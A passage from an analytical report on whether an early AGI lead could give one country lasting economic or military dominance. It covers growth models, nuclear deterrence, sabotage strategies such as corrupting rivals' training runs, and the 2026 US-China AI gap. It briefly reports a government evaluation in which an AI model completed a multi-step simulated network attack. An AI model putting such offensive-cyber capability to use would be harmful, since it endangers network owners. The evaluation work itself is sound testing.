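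Davidson replied that the followers would have AI too. An AI that can design a product quickly should be able to copy one at least as quickly, since it has a finished example to study. Kokotajlo answered that he meant a period in which only the leader had superintelligence and everyone else's AI was much weaker.

Each of them is right about the case he describes, so the dispute depends on how long the leader's AI stays far ahead compared with how long it takes to build factories. Davidson expects that soon after AGI, the stock of machines and buildings will take about a year to double. A rival six months behind in AI would then have time to catch up before the leader's industry had grown much. If factories doubled every month, the leader's industry would grow 64-fold in those six months. Companies such as ASML would also have some bargaining power in Davidson's case, because they could wait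 a few months and work with the second-placed developer.

### Resources in space

A country could also outgrow the others by taking resources that nobody owns yet. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that collected most of the rest would have far more energy than everyone else combined.

It is less clear that claiming resources in space would create dominance. If countries claimed them in proportion to their economies, their shares would stay the same. Davidson argues that the claims could still make a temporary lead permanent. A country that had 90% of world output when countries made their claims would keep 90% of the resources, even after others had matched its technology. Its share would rise further only if the first country to arrive could take nearly everything, which he considers plausible but unproven.

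Davidson deliberately leaves out military intervention. This is a large omission, because a nuclear-armed country might threaten war to stop another from taking the solar system.

He also thinks it unlikely but possible that a single company could outgrow the rest of the world. In his example, the company acquires $1 trillion of machines and buildings and has nine months before competitors match its AI. If its capital doubled every month, it would end with $512 trillion, compared with about $400 trillion in the rest of the world. Even if the company were American, its advantage might fail the command test.

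### RAND's model of a leader and a follower

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), written for the think tank RAND, presents a formal model of when an early lead in AGI lasts. Sytsma uses the title phrase to mean a lead that reinforces itself through economic feedback, so that a follower cannot restore the balance in time. He stresses that such a lead would not by itself allow one country to coerce another.

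The model has a leader and a follower, and in it AI can fully replace human labour. It tracks the gaps between leader and follower in the quality of their AI technology (Δx), how widely they deploy it (Δz), their computing hardware (Δh) and their income (Δy). Each gap is the natural logarithm of the leader's level divided by the follower's. Zero means parity, 0.69 means the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 means a hundred times as much.

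The change in each gap per year is:

Change in Δx = φ + λxΔx + β × min(Δz, Δh)

Change in Δz = ξ + ρΔx + λzΔz − τ × max(Δz − Δh, 0)

Change in Δh = ψ + μΔy + λhΔh

| Symbol | Meaning | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| φ, ξ, ψ | The leader's temporary head starts in technology, deployment and hardware | 0 to 1 |
| λx | Effect of the technology gap on its own growth: negative if copying closes it, positive if better AI speeds up AI research | −0.30 to 0.50 |
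| λz | The same for deployment | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| λh | The same for hardware | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| β | How much wider use improves the technology | 0 to 1 |
| ρ | How much better technology widens its use | 0 to 1 |
| μ | How much extra income adds to hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 |
| τ | How strongly a hardware shortage limits deployment | 0.1 to 0.9 |

The expression min(Δz, Δh) means a country learns only from AI it has the hardware to run. The τ term is zero until the deployment gap exceeds the hardware gap. A λx of −0.14 would halve the technology gap in about five years if nothing else affected it.

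Income depends on technology, deployment and ordinary capital such as machines and buildings. Sytsma writes the income gap as Δy = αΔκ + (1 − α)(Δx + Δz), where Δx, Δz and Δκ are the gaps in technology, deployment and capital per person, and α is capital's share of income, set at 0.3. If investment responds quickly to productivity, the equation simplifies to Δy = Δx + Δz. When hardware is short, Δh replaces Δz.

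### When the gap widens

Once the head starts have ended, only feedback determines whether the gap grows. If hardware is plentiful, the gap fades when λx + λz is negative and βρ is smaller than λxλz. When both λs are negative, a deployment gap of 1 can sustain a technology gap of β/|λx|, and a technology gap of 1 can sustain a deployment gap of ρ/|λz|. One round of feedback, from deployment to technology and back, therefore multiplies a gap by βρ/(λxλz). If that number is above 1, the second condition fails and the gap grows, even though copying would close each part of it separately.

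If hardware is scarce and investment is fast, the feedback loop runs through income. AI earns money, the money buys hardware, and the hardware allows wider use, which improves the AI. The gap then fades when λx + λh + μ is negative and βμ is smaller than λx(λh + μ). Slow investment complicates the second case, but it mostly delays widening rather than preventing it.

Sytsma illustrates the model with four sets of values. The table applies the two product conditions to them by hand.

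| | Plentiful hardware: βρ against λxλz | Short hardware: βμ against λx(λh + μ) |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling wall | 0.005 is below 0.0625: fades | 0.0005 is below 0.06: fades |
| Stable gap | 0.08 is above 0.0225: widens | 0.010 is below 0.015: fades |
| Development flywheel | 0.81 is above 0.04: widens | 0.09 is above 0.02: widens |
| Intelligence explosion | 0.01 is above −0.01: widens | 0.015 is above 0.005: widens |

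In the flywheel case, β and ρ are both 0.9, while λx and λz are both −0.2. Rivals copy quickly and AI does not directly speed up AI research, but the gap still widens because use and quality strongly reinforce each other. With plentiful hardware, the log gap would double about every year, so a twofold lead would become fourfold after about one year and sixteenfold after about two. But hardware would soon run short, and the log gap would then take about four and a half years to double.

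The "stable gap" does fade, but half of it would remain after about 32 years. It lasts this long only because hardware is scarce. If hardware became plentiful, the gap would widen with the same parameter values. A leader in this position could turn a lasting but limited advantage into a growing one by building enough data centres and chip factories.

This makes the hardware route important for China as well as the United States. In an online summary, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma argues that countries could have equally good models while the gap between them in deployment and infrastructure kept growing. China could therefore gain an advantage even without the best models, because it can build infrastructure and deploy technology on a large scale.

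### What the simulations found

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with randomly chosen values and followed each run for 20 years. He varied the initial head start from 3 to 24 months and used both fast and slow investment. Depending on these settings, between 20% and 24% of the runs converged, and between 39% and 62% reached a hundredfold income gap. To reach that gap from parity in 20 years, the leader must grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower. That is about four times China's advantage over the United States during its long catch-up.

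Longer head starts made extreme gaps more common. With fast investment, the share of runs that reached a hundredfold gap rose from 46% with a three-month head start to 62% with a two-year one. But longer head starts had little effect on how many runs converged, because convergence depends on the feedback and not on the initial lead.

Some of the widening gaps mattered little in practice. In the runs that diverged without reaching a hundredfold gap, the leader's income averaged only about 30% higher than the follower's after 20 years.

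These percentages depend heavily on the range Sytsma chose for λx, which nobody has measured, so they are not probabilities of what will happen. Sytsma drew λx evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so AI progress reinforced itself by assumption in about 62% of the draws.

Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 (96%) had a positive λx. Sytsma classifies all of these as intelligence explosions, even if deployment or hardware also contributed to the gap. About 2,500 of the 4,000 runs should have had a positive λx, so roughly 78% of those reached a hundredfold gap, compared with about 5% (82) of the remaining 1,500 or so. Someone who put the chance of self-reinforcing progress at 20% could combine these rates and get about a 20% chance of a hundredfold gap, instead of the 51% in Sytsma's full sample. That estimate would still depend on his ranges for everything else.

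The upper limit for λx is also questionable. Sytsma starts from evidence that better software doubles the effective computing power of AI about every six months, a growth rate of 1.4 a year in logarithms. He assumes that automated research would make this growth four times as fast, that half of the extra progress would affect the technology gap, and that the leader would keep a quarter of that. The result is 3 × 1.4 × 0.5 × 0.25, or about 0.5. But this is the amount added to the gap each year, while λx is the percentage rate at which the gap grows. The two are equal only when the leader's technology is already about 2.7 times as good as the follower's.

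The model also holds the strength of copying constant. Sytsma notes that if followers caught up faster when they were further behind, some gaps that grow without limit in the model would instead settle at a large but finite size. Historical catch-up growth suggests that something like this often happens.

### What a follower could do about it

Sytsma took the runs that ended in a hundredfold gap and let the follower respond once the leader was five times as rich. One response, "full-stack denial", slows the leader's research and restricts its hardware. Another, "ecosystem containment", limits how widely other countries adopt the leader's AI, for example through technical standards and rules on government purchases. The table gives the share of runs in which each response prevented a hundredfold gap within the 20 years.

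| Response | AI progress reinforces itself | AI progress does not reinforce itself |
|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial: weak | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Full-stack denial: medium | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Full-stack denial: strong | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Ecosystem containment: weak | 0.3% | 9.6% |
| Ecosystem containment: medium | 0.6% | 14.5% |
| Ecosystem containment: strong | 0.8% | 19.3% |

Self-reinforcing progress was hard to stop partly because of how Sytsma defined the responses. Medium denial lowers λx by 0.04, so a value of 0.30 becomes 0.26 and the gap keeps widening. A rival that could sabotage the leader's research might reduce λx by much more. The right-hand column is based on only about 80 runs.

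Acting earlier helped most when AI progress reinforced itself. In that case, strong denial prevented a hundredfold gap in about 25% of runs if the follower acted early, but in 11.5% if it waited until the gap was fivefold. The follower might not have long to decide. Sytsma's online summary, *Decisive Economic Advantage*, gives a median time to a hundredfold gap of about 10 years with an intelligence explosion and about 14.5 years without one. Some runs with an intelligence explosion took as little as three years.

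If the United States were the leader, the country trying to restrict its hardware would probably be China. China's controls on rare earths show that it has some means of doing this. But Sytsma's model only changes the values when the follower responds. It does not account for whether the follower could carry out the policy or how the leader would retaliate.

### Is AI speeding up its own development?

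The most useful evidence would show whether λx is positive. The best available figures come from AI companies, which have a commercial interest in the results. In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of the share of its AI research and development that Claude models lead under human supervision. That share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. It did not find a sustained doubling in the pace of progress.

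AI can automate a large share of research work and still speed up research only modestly. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would be about 1.35 times as fast. To double the pace, AI would have to do half the work instantly. The real gain could be larger, because AI also helps with work that people still lead, or smaller, because AI takes time and people have to check what it does.

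Amodei's claim that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer can also be true, if the increase was less than a doubling or had not lasted long. But even a large increase would not show that λx is positive, because the leader pulls away only if AI speeds up its own research more than its rivals', and rivals can use AI too.

### What economists expect for growth

Most published forecasts imply much slower growth than Davidson or Sytsma consider possible. The Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) collects estimates of how much AI will add to output. The economist Daron Acemoglu expects it to raise American output by 0.9 to 1.6% over ten years. Goldman Sachs expects 7% worldwide over the same period, and a Bank for International Settlements paper by Aldasoro and colleagues estimates 20 to 45% for the United States. For comparison,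 a 2010 study estimated that the information technology revolution raised American output by about 14%.

Even 45% over ten years is only about 3.8 percentage points of extra growth a year. If the United States got all of that extra growth and its rivals got none, its economy would roughly double relative to theirs in 20 years. That would reverse much of China's catch-up but would fall far short of a hundredfold gap.

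The Council, which advises the White House, argues that recent investment seems to rule out the lowest estimates. AI-related investment added 1.3% to American output at an annual rate in the first half of 2025. This does not refute Acemoglu, whose estimate concerns later productivity gains, because building a data centre counts as output whether or not its AI makes anyone more productive. Weak productivity figures today would not prove him right either, because companies can take decades to benefit from a new technology.

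These forecasts assume that AI will replace only part of human labour. The Council leaves AGI outside the scope of its analysis, but cites a 2001 paper in which the economist Robin Hanson found that growth could reach 45% a year if machines could do all human work. If two countries started out equal and one grew at that rate while the other grew at 5%, the first would be a hundred times as large in about 14 years. But if the second country obtained the same technology two years after the first, the leader would end up only about twice as large, and that ratio would hold unless growth kept accelerating, as it does in Davidson's formula.

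The Council takes its title from the original "Great Divergence", in which industrialising countries pulled away from the rest of the world. Output per person in Mali was roughly a fifth of Britain's in 1800 and is about a twenty-fifth today, although Mali can now buy most of the same technology. AI could similarly leave behind countries that lack the money, electricity and skills to use it widely, even if China kept pace with the United States. The American lead over poor countries would then grow, but China would still be a rival of similar size.

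## Whether AI could overcome nuclear retaliation and the need for troops

Even an enormous economic lead would not by itself let the United States dictate to a nuclear-armed country. The United States and South Korea have about 1,000 times the output of North Korea, yet they cannot make it give up its nuclear weapons. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace made this comparison on the 80,000 Hours podcast. In *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?* (2025), he and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, had examined whether AI could remove the protection that nuclear weapons give.

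In Perry World House's collection on AGI, the political scientist James Fearon compares nuclear brinkmanship to an auction, which a weaker country can win if it cares more about the result. AI would end such contests only if it let the United States destroy a rival's weapons before launch, block the order to launch them, or shoot down the missiles that were launched.

### Finding submarines

Missile submarines are probably the hardest part of a nuclear arsenal to find. They patrol tens of millions of square miles of ocean, and seawater blocks radar, so navies mostly have to listen for them. Modern submarines are so quiet that a British and a French one, both carrying nuclear missiles, collided in the Atlantic in 2009.

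AI could help find submarines by combining faint signals that mean little separately. Winter-Levy mentions sonar readings, satellite radar images of the wake a submarine leaves on the surface, and the small disturbance its steel hull makes in the Earth's magnetic field. Underwater drones could then follow the submarine. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* adds that sensors in narrow passages, such as the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, could detect submarines on their way to the open ocean. The US Navy tracked Soviet submarines fairly well there during parts of the Cold War, when they were noisier than American ones, but according to Winter-Levy it never came close to being able to destroy them all at once.

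Most underwater drones have little endurance and cannot communicate over long distances without revealing their location. Covering even part of the ocean would take a huge number of them, many in waters that a rival could defend. The rival could also jam the sensors, play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers, or keep its real submarines close to home. Fearon repeats a suggestion that Russia could put missile submarines in Lake Baikal. Winter-Levy cites a study by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain a reliable means of retaliation for at least another 20 years.

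Pimpale (2026) makes the most detailed opposing case in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*. He proposes a dense network of radar satellites to spot wakes, and laser satellites that could detect even a stationary submarine down to 200 metres in clear weather. That depth looks optimistic. NASA's ICESat-2, whose laser was designed mainly to measure ice, can detect the seabed down to only about 40 metres in clear water. Pimpale accepts that satellites would reveal a submarine only for a while and that underwater drones would have to track it continuously, so his plan depends on solving the problems of endurance and communication.

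### Finding mobile launchers

AI is more promising for finding missile launchers on land. Satellites and aircraft collect more images than analysts can examine, and AI already recognises vehicles in images well. China displays its launchers in parades, which provides pictures for training a system.

A launcher can still drive away after an attacker finds it. Suppose it travels at 60 kilometres an hour in any direction, and one warhead destroys any launcher within 3 kilometres. Thirty minutes after the last sighting, the launcher could be anywhere in an area of about 2,800 square kilometres, and the attacker would need at least 100 warheads to cover it. After ten minutes the attacker would need at least 11, and after five minutes at least three. Real launchers mostly keep to roads, so the attacker's task is easier than in this invented example.

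Part of the delay is the half-hour flight of a long-range missile, which faster analysis cannot shorten. But Pimpale notes that a missile fired from a submarine on a low path could cover 2,000 kilometres in about ten minutes. AI would therefore help most if the attacker had missiles nearby or could redirect missiles in flight.

The defender has cheap ways to respond that don't require AI as good as the attacker's. Lalwani cites Thomas MacDonald's suggestion to stretch netting over roads and build decoys. Faster launchers would also help, because doubling their speed quadruples the area an attacker has to cover. In a crisis, the defender could also destroy or blind satellites, although that would be very provocative.

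AI may damage a country's confidence in its launchers well before it makes a disarming strike possible. A RAND report quoted in Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018) warned that even a modest improvement in combining data on missile positions "might substantially undermine a state's sense of security".

### Missile defence

Missile defences would have to stop only the weapons that survived a first strike. That is still very difficult, because warheads travel at about 20 times the speed of sound. AI could predict their paths, help tell them from decoys and design lighter interceptors. But decoys usually cost less than interceptors, and a rival can disguise its missile tests so that American systems learn the wrong patterns. One proposed American system, whose cost Winter-Levy puts at about $3.5 trillion over 20 years, might stop North Korea's missiles but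 not Russia's.

Pimpale thinks AI could make defence affordable. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor to stop it costs $10 million, so building more missiles always beats building more interceptors. He expects AI to be able to cut the cost of military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s, by automating most of the engineering and office work. A country with a large AI lead would get these savings while its rivals' costs stayed the same. If interceptors cost $100,000, building more of them would make sense.

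Pimpale's figures do not support a saving that large. A tenfold saving would bring the interceptor down to $1 million, the same as the missile, while getting it to $100,000 would require a hundredfold saving. His cost evidence comes from two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, which spend 28 to 48% of their money on research and development and 21 to 22% on sales and administration. If AI did all of this work for nothing, their costs would fall by roughly half to two-thirds. The rest of a tenfold saving would have to come from production. Pimpale argues that many parts are expensive mainly because of engineering and testing. His example is the star tracker, which satellites use to work out which way they are pointing. It can cost over $100,000, although its components may cost only a few thousand. This makes large savings on some equipment plausible, but it is weak evidence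 for a tenfold saving on everything an attacker would need.

He also proposes placing tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. Satellites in low orbit circle the Earth in about 90 minutes, so most of the interceptors would be in the wrong place at any given moment.

Even a perfect shield against missiles would leave other ways to deliver a bomb. Russia has been developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo meant to cross an ocean by itself, apparently in part because it was worried about American missile defences. Fearon adds that a desperate country could try to smuggle weapons in. He thinks a perfect defence would be even harder to achieve than a disarming strike.

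### Disrupting command systems

An attacker would not need to destroy the weapons if it could stop anyone from ordering their use. According to Lalwani, American nuclear command consists of more than 150 separate systems, including satellites, radars, aircraft and bunkers. AI might help an attacker track mobile command posts on land and in the air, but it would do little against the deepest bunkers, some of which are about 700 metres underground. An attacker may know where these bunkers are, but even a direct nuclear hit would probably not destroy them.

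Winter-Levy considers cyber operations both the most plausible way for AI to undermine nuclear retaliation and the hardest to assess. AI could find software flaws that let an intruder blind early-warning systems or delay orders. Nuclear states can respond by running several networks on different software and disconnecting them from the internet. Fearon also suggests using printed tables of random codes. He expects any disruption to be temporary, so the attacker would have to destroy the weapons before the system recovered. Some countries have prepared for a complete loss of command. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to ensure retaliation if its leaders were dead, although accounts differ on how automatic it was.

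CNAS's *Averting AI Armageddon* (2025) argues that the danger from AI in this area depends on what role people keep, whether AI becomes a single point of failure, and whether AI favours attack or defence. The defender largely controls the first two. A country that relied on one AI system for early warning would be a much easier target than one with dozens of separate systems and officers who can overrule them.

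Evaluations show that AI models are rapidly getting better at hacking. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to attack, from first reconnaissance to full control. In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts. No earlier model had completed it, and newer models are even more capable.

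This is good evidence that AI can carry out long attacks on weakly defended networks. But nobody was defending AISI's simulated network, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. An attacker targeting a nuclear command network would have to break into systems that may have no outside connection, then stay hidden, possibly for months. It would then have to disable many different systems at the same moment, and succeed on the first attempt, because a failed attempt could look like the start of a nuclear attack.

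### Confidence without a rehearsal

An American president would have to believe the strike would work before ordering it. Suppose the attacker had a 95% chance of destroying all of a rival's submarines, the same chance of destroying all its mobile launchers, and the same chance of destroying all its silos. If these outcomes were independent, the chance of destroying everything would be only about 86%. Missile defence or disruption of the rival's command system might make up for some failures, but these would also be untested in nuclear war.

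An attacker would also find it hard to know whether 95% was the right number. To be 95% confident that a procedure works at least 99% of the time, an engineer needs about 300 successful trials in a row. An attacker can test parts of the plan, for example by following a rival's submarines in peacetime, but it cannot run even one full trial against the real opponent. The rival may have decoys or procedures saved for a war. Fearon doubts that even AGI could reliably estimate the chance of success, because the operation would involve thousands of uncertain steps.

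Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, goes further and argues that combining the sensor data may be beyond any computer, however intelligent. Winter-Levy is not sure he would go that far. A forum post, *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, concludes that a large technological lead could make a disarming strike possible, but not with enough certainty to justify the risk.

AI could more plausibly reduce the number of warheads that get through from hundreds to a few. Strategists who favour damage limitation would value that, but it would not pass the disarming test. Pimpale adds that more accurate missiles would allow smaller warheads, which he thinks could keep deaths in the target country to tens of thousands. That might make a president more willing to attack, but the attack would be no more certain to succeed.

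Very fast AI progress is the best reason to doubt that deterrence will hold. Most countermeasures take months or years, and Winter-Levy accepts that a rival could be vulnerable for a time if AI improved faster than the rival could adapt. He points out that the United States could secretly improve its analysis of data it already collects, but could not hide thousands of new satellites or underwater drones. A sudden breakthrough would therefore threaten land-based launchers more than submarines, because finding submarines probably requires new sensors. A rival with missiles both on land and at sea would still have its submarines.

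The case against a disarming strike is therefore strong if rivals can see the danger coming and have a few years to respond. It is weaker for China than for Russia, because China's arsenal is smaller and less ready to fire.

### Machines in place of soldiers

Against countries without nuclear weapons, the United States mainly lacks people to hold territory. Machines already do some of the work of soldiers. In 2026 a person still chooses the target for most military drones, though some drones can steer themselves over the last stretch if jamming breaks the connection. In Ukraine, ground robots carry supplies, evacuate the wounded and sometimes fight. In July 2025 a Ukrainian brigade said it had captured Russian soldiers using only drones and ground robots. People still had to operate, repair and supply those machines, so the machines moved soldiers out of danger more than they replaced them.

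Drones may also help defenders more than attackers. Fearon expects AI to favour defence on land, because it makes weapons more accurate and an attacker has to leave cover to advance. Early adopters can still win limited wars, as Azerbaijan did with the help of drones in Nagorno-Karabakh. But an invader's machines would have to survive in the open, which is harder than hitting an advancing enemy from a distance.

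Production is a weakness for the United States, which buys far fewer drones than Ukraine makes. China makes most of the world's small commercial drones, and many of the motors and batteries in drones made elsewhere. It also leads in robots. Factories in China installed about 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, compared with about 34,000 in the United States, according to the International Federation of Robotics. Companies worldwide shipped only about 13,000 humanoid robots in 2025, most of them Chinese. If the United States had the best AI but had to buy the machines from China, it would gain little from combining the two in a conflict with China.

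Production of humanoid robots is also far too small for an occupation, and today's models could not do the job anyway. By the planners' ratio, an occupation would take about 1.8 million security personnel in Iran and 28 million in China. If one robot could replace one person and production doubled every year from 13,000 a year, building enough would take a little over seven years for Iran and a little over 11 for China. Robots that worked day and night could reduce the number required, while breakdowns and sabotage would increase it.

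AI could replace some police and officials sooner than soldiers. It can already search camera footage, listen to phone calls and translate, so an occupier would need fewer informers and interpreters. Running a country is harder to automate. Fearon argues that AI cannot settle who should get what, because people disagree about what is fair and have reasons to hide what they want. An occupier that divided up land, water or government jobs would still make enemies.

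AI will probably reduce the number of troops an occupier needs long before it removes the need for them. This reduction would matter most in small countries or where much of the population accepts the occupier.

### Why a rival might attack first

The belief that AI could produce a decisive weapon may cause a war even if it is false. RAND's Jim Mitre told the US Senate in March 2025 that AGI might suddenly lead to "a decisive wonder weapon" (The Washington Times, 2025). Karl Mueller, also of RAND, argues in the Perry World House collection that stability depends on what leaders believe about AGI, regardless of what it can really do. A government that feared losing its deterrent might therefore strike first.

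A frightened country could also make its nuclear forces more dangerous without attacking anyone. It might plan to launch on warning, let junior commanders fire without orders, or rely on an AI system to detect attacks. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that states will take fewer such risks the more they trust their ability to retaliate. The AI system would have to learn largely from simulated attacks, since there are almost no real examples. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a malfunction. An officer who trusted the system more might have reported an attack.

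In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a form of deterrence based on the fear of being overtaken, which they call "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM). If one state makes a bid for AI dominance, its rivals sabotage the project before it succeeds. They could start by stealing information and secretly corrupting training runs, then move on to open cyberattacks and finally bomb data centres. Each state knows that its rivals can do this, so none makes the attempt. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that the great powers are already in this position, because data centres are large, hard to hide and easy to damage.

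*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by a RAND researcher, lists several objections to threatening to attack a rival's AI projects to keep it from reaching superintelligence. Neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, so the threat is not credible. Intelligence on a rival's progress would be too unreliable to justify starting a war, and there is no obvious threshold at which to attack. A country that reached superintelligence first could also block the attack.

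The objection about thresholds is the most damaging. Nuclear deterrence works partly because everyone can tell when a nuclear weapon has exploded, whereas CNAS warns that AGI may emerge gradually and out of sight. A state could therefore attack too early after a false alarm or wait too long. The objection about targets is less persuasive, because a saboteur would not need to destroy every data centre to delay a project, and cyberattacks might be enough. The point about superintelligence assumes that it would bring protection almost immediately, but even a brilliant defensive plan would take time to carry out.

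Mueller describes three ways to discourage an attack on AI projects. A government can make the attack unlikely to succeed, for example by protecting data centres. It can threaten to retaliate, though that works poorly against secret sabotage because the victim may not know who was responsible. Or it can offer a rival something better than attacking, such as a share of the technology.

### RAND's game and the Rideout strategy

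*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) uses game theory to explain why the United States and China might sabotage each other even though both would be better off cooperating. It starts from the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose, using invented payoffs, that each country gets 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both commit sabotage. If only one commits sabotage, it gets 4 and its victim gets 1. Whatever China does, the United States gains a point by choosing sabotage, and the same is true for China. Both therefore choose sabotage and get 2, when they could have had 3 by cooperating.

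Root then adds wonder weapons, repeated rounds and preemptive strikes, and finds that each makes the competition worse. Repeated rounds usually help players cooperate, because they can punish a cheat in the next round. But if losing one round could leave a country permanently behind, it may never get the chance to punish the cheat. Root finds more room for cooperation once he includes dangers that both countries share, such as AI that escapes control or spreads to terrorists.

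The model shows how sabotage could be rational, but not how likely it is. Its result depends on the payoffs, and a country that expected sabotage to lead to nuclear war would rank the outcomes differently. If each country considered mutual sabotage worse than being the only one sabotaged, the game would no longer be a Prisoner's Dilemma, because each would prefer to hold back if it expected the other to commit sabotage.

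*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes a way to change those payoffs. Frelinger and Mueller argue that the belief in an overwhelming and lasting first-mover advantage is itself a serious danger to the United States, because it drives countries into an all-out race. Their strategy draws on the Cold War, when the superpowers became less afraid of a surprise attack once they had weapons that could survive one. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to develop ways to counter AI-enabled weapons. The aim is to survive the transition to AGI without disaster, whoever gets there first, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

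Resilience would reduce the pressure on American leaders to attack a Chinese project, because coming second would no longer mean defeat. It would do less to reassure China if the United States was ahead. Well-protected American data centres would be harder for China to sabotage, so China might decide it had to act sooner. Rideout could calm both sides only if China also believed it could survive coming second. The best evidence for that would be nuclear forces that AI could not find.

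## The American AI lead in 2026 and who controls it

In late 2026 the best American AI models are several months ahead of the best Chinese ones, and the United States has far more computing power than China. But the US government does not fully control this lead, because American companies own the models and depend on foreign factories for their chips.

### The lead layer by layer

To lead in AI, a country needs chips, data centres, money, electricity and researchers as well as good models. The table's figures for models and investment come from Infobae's *China, Estados Unidos y la carrera por un nuevo tipo de imperio* (2026), which summarises the *Foreign Affairs* essay by Ferguson, Klaassen and Schmidt. Segal gives the figures for computing clusters and researchers. The chip figure is a forecast from *China's AI Chip Deficit* (2025) by Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council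 official who supports export controls.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Models, October 2026 | about six months ahead in chatbots and software tools | ahead in AI for robots and factories |
| Computing clusters, May 2025 | about 75% of world performance | 15% |
| AI computing power produced, 2026 forecast | Nvidia: 100 | Huawei: 4 |
| Investment | over $600 billion by large technology companies in 2026 | $295 billion by the state over five years |
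| Electricity generated, 2025 | about 4.4 trillion kWh | over 10 trillion kWh |
| Researchers | attracts the most talented | trains close to half of the top tier |
| Industrial robots installed, 2024 | 34,000 | 295,000 |

The often-quoted cluster figures are out of date. They come from Epoch AI, a research organisation whose list of clusters covered only an estimated 10 to 20% of world capacity. Investment since then suggests that the American share has not shrunk. China's state plan works out at $59 billion a year, about a tenth of what the American companies are spending. The real difference is smaller, because the Chinese figure excludes private companies such as Alibaba and building is cheaper in China.

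China has plenty of electricity, so it can run less efficient chips, but it does not have enough of those either. The United States has the chips, but its grid cannot keep up with demand from data centres. The American advantage in researchers depends partly on immigration, so stricter visa rules or better offers from Chinese companies could reduce it.

Adoption is the hardest layer to compare. In 2026, 22% of American firms told the Census Bureau that they used AI, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis. China's main AI plan, the AI+ Initiative, aims for AI devices and agents to reach more than 70% penetration by 2027, but that figure is a target and doesn't measure the share of firms using AI. According to Transformer, the plan never mentions AGI and concentrates on spreading AI through industry. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Trilemma + Open-Weight Proliferation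 + the "Singularity Delusion"* (2026), the economics writer Sebastian Mallaby argues that adoption may decide the race, much as Ding argues about earlier technologies. If he is right, a few months' lead in models is worth little by itself.

### Why estimates of the model gap differ

Researchers usually measure the gap between American and Chinese AI in months, by checking when an American model first reached the score that a Chinese model has now. In May 2026 Epoch AI put the gap between open-weight and closed models at about four months. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, while a closed one stays on its developer's servers. Most of the best open models are Chinese and most of the best closed ones are American, so this gap is a reasonable substitute for the one between the countries, though it leaves out closed Chinese models.

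In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute found that two Chinese models were four to seven months behind American models on cyber tasks. Cyber ability matters more for military power than chatbot quality does, but the result may not apply to other skills.

Stanford University's AI Index compares scores, so its gap looks much smaller. On a website where users choose between two anonymous answers, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025, and was 2.7% in March 2026. Many users ask questions that both models answer well, so their votes don't measure much of the difference. Artificial Analysis, a company that combines harder tests into one index, scored Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 in September 2026. Xiaomi said its MiMo-V2.6-Pro, the leading open-weight model, scored 46.3.

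The same gap in points can also represent more or less time, depending on how fast the leader improves. A rival 10 points behind is six months behind if the leader gains 20 points a year, but a year behind if progress slows to 10 points a year.

All these estimates cover models that outsiders can test. American companies also have unreleased models, such as the one that wrote the 722 mathematical manuscripts OpenAI published in October 2026. Chinese companies may have better unreleased models too. Four to seven months is a fair estimate of the gap between released models, but the gap between the companies' best internal models could be longer or shorter.

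### From a Dutch machine to an American data centre

Making the most advanced chips requires a machine from the Dutch company ASML. A laser in the machine hits tens of thousands of droplets of molten tin every second to produce extreme ultraviolet light, which mirrors from the German company Zeiss direct to print circuits on silicon. The Dutch government can block exports of these machines and does not let them go to China. The United States also has leverage over ASML because the company makes its light sources in San Diego.

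Nvidia designs its chips in California, but the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan. South Korean companies supply most of the fast memory, and TSMC joins the memory and the processor into one package. Taiwan or South Korea could block exports, though both rely on American protection. China could stop production with a blockade or an attack on Taiwan, and it could withhold minerals, as it did in the rare-earth dispute. TSMC began making Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Arizona in 2025, but at first it had to package them in Taiwan.

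Other companies build the chips into servers and ship them to American data centres. A utility can delay a data centre's connection to the grid, and local authorities can refuse it planning permission. Infobae mentions opposition to new data centres in Texas and Utah.

Some of these interruptions would take effect much faster than others. If ASML stopped deliveries, existing chip factories could keep working until they needed parts or repairs. If Taiwan's factories stopped, the supply of new AI chips would collapse within months. American data centres would keep running with the chips they had, but the United States could no longer add computing power quickly. China's AI companies depend less on TSMC, so a war over Taiwan could shrink the American lead in compute even if China lost.

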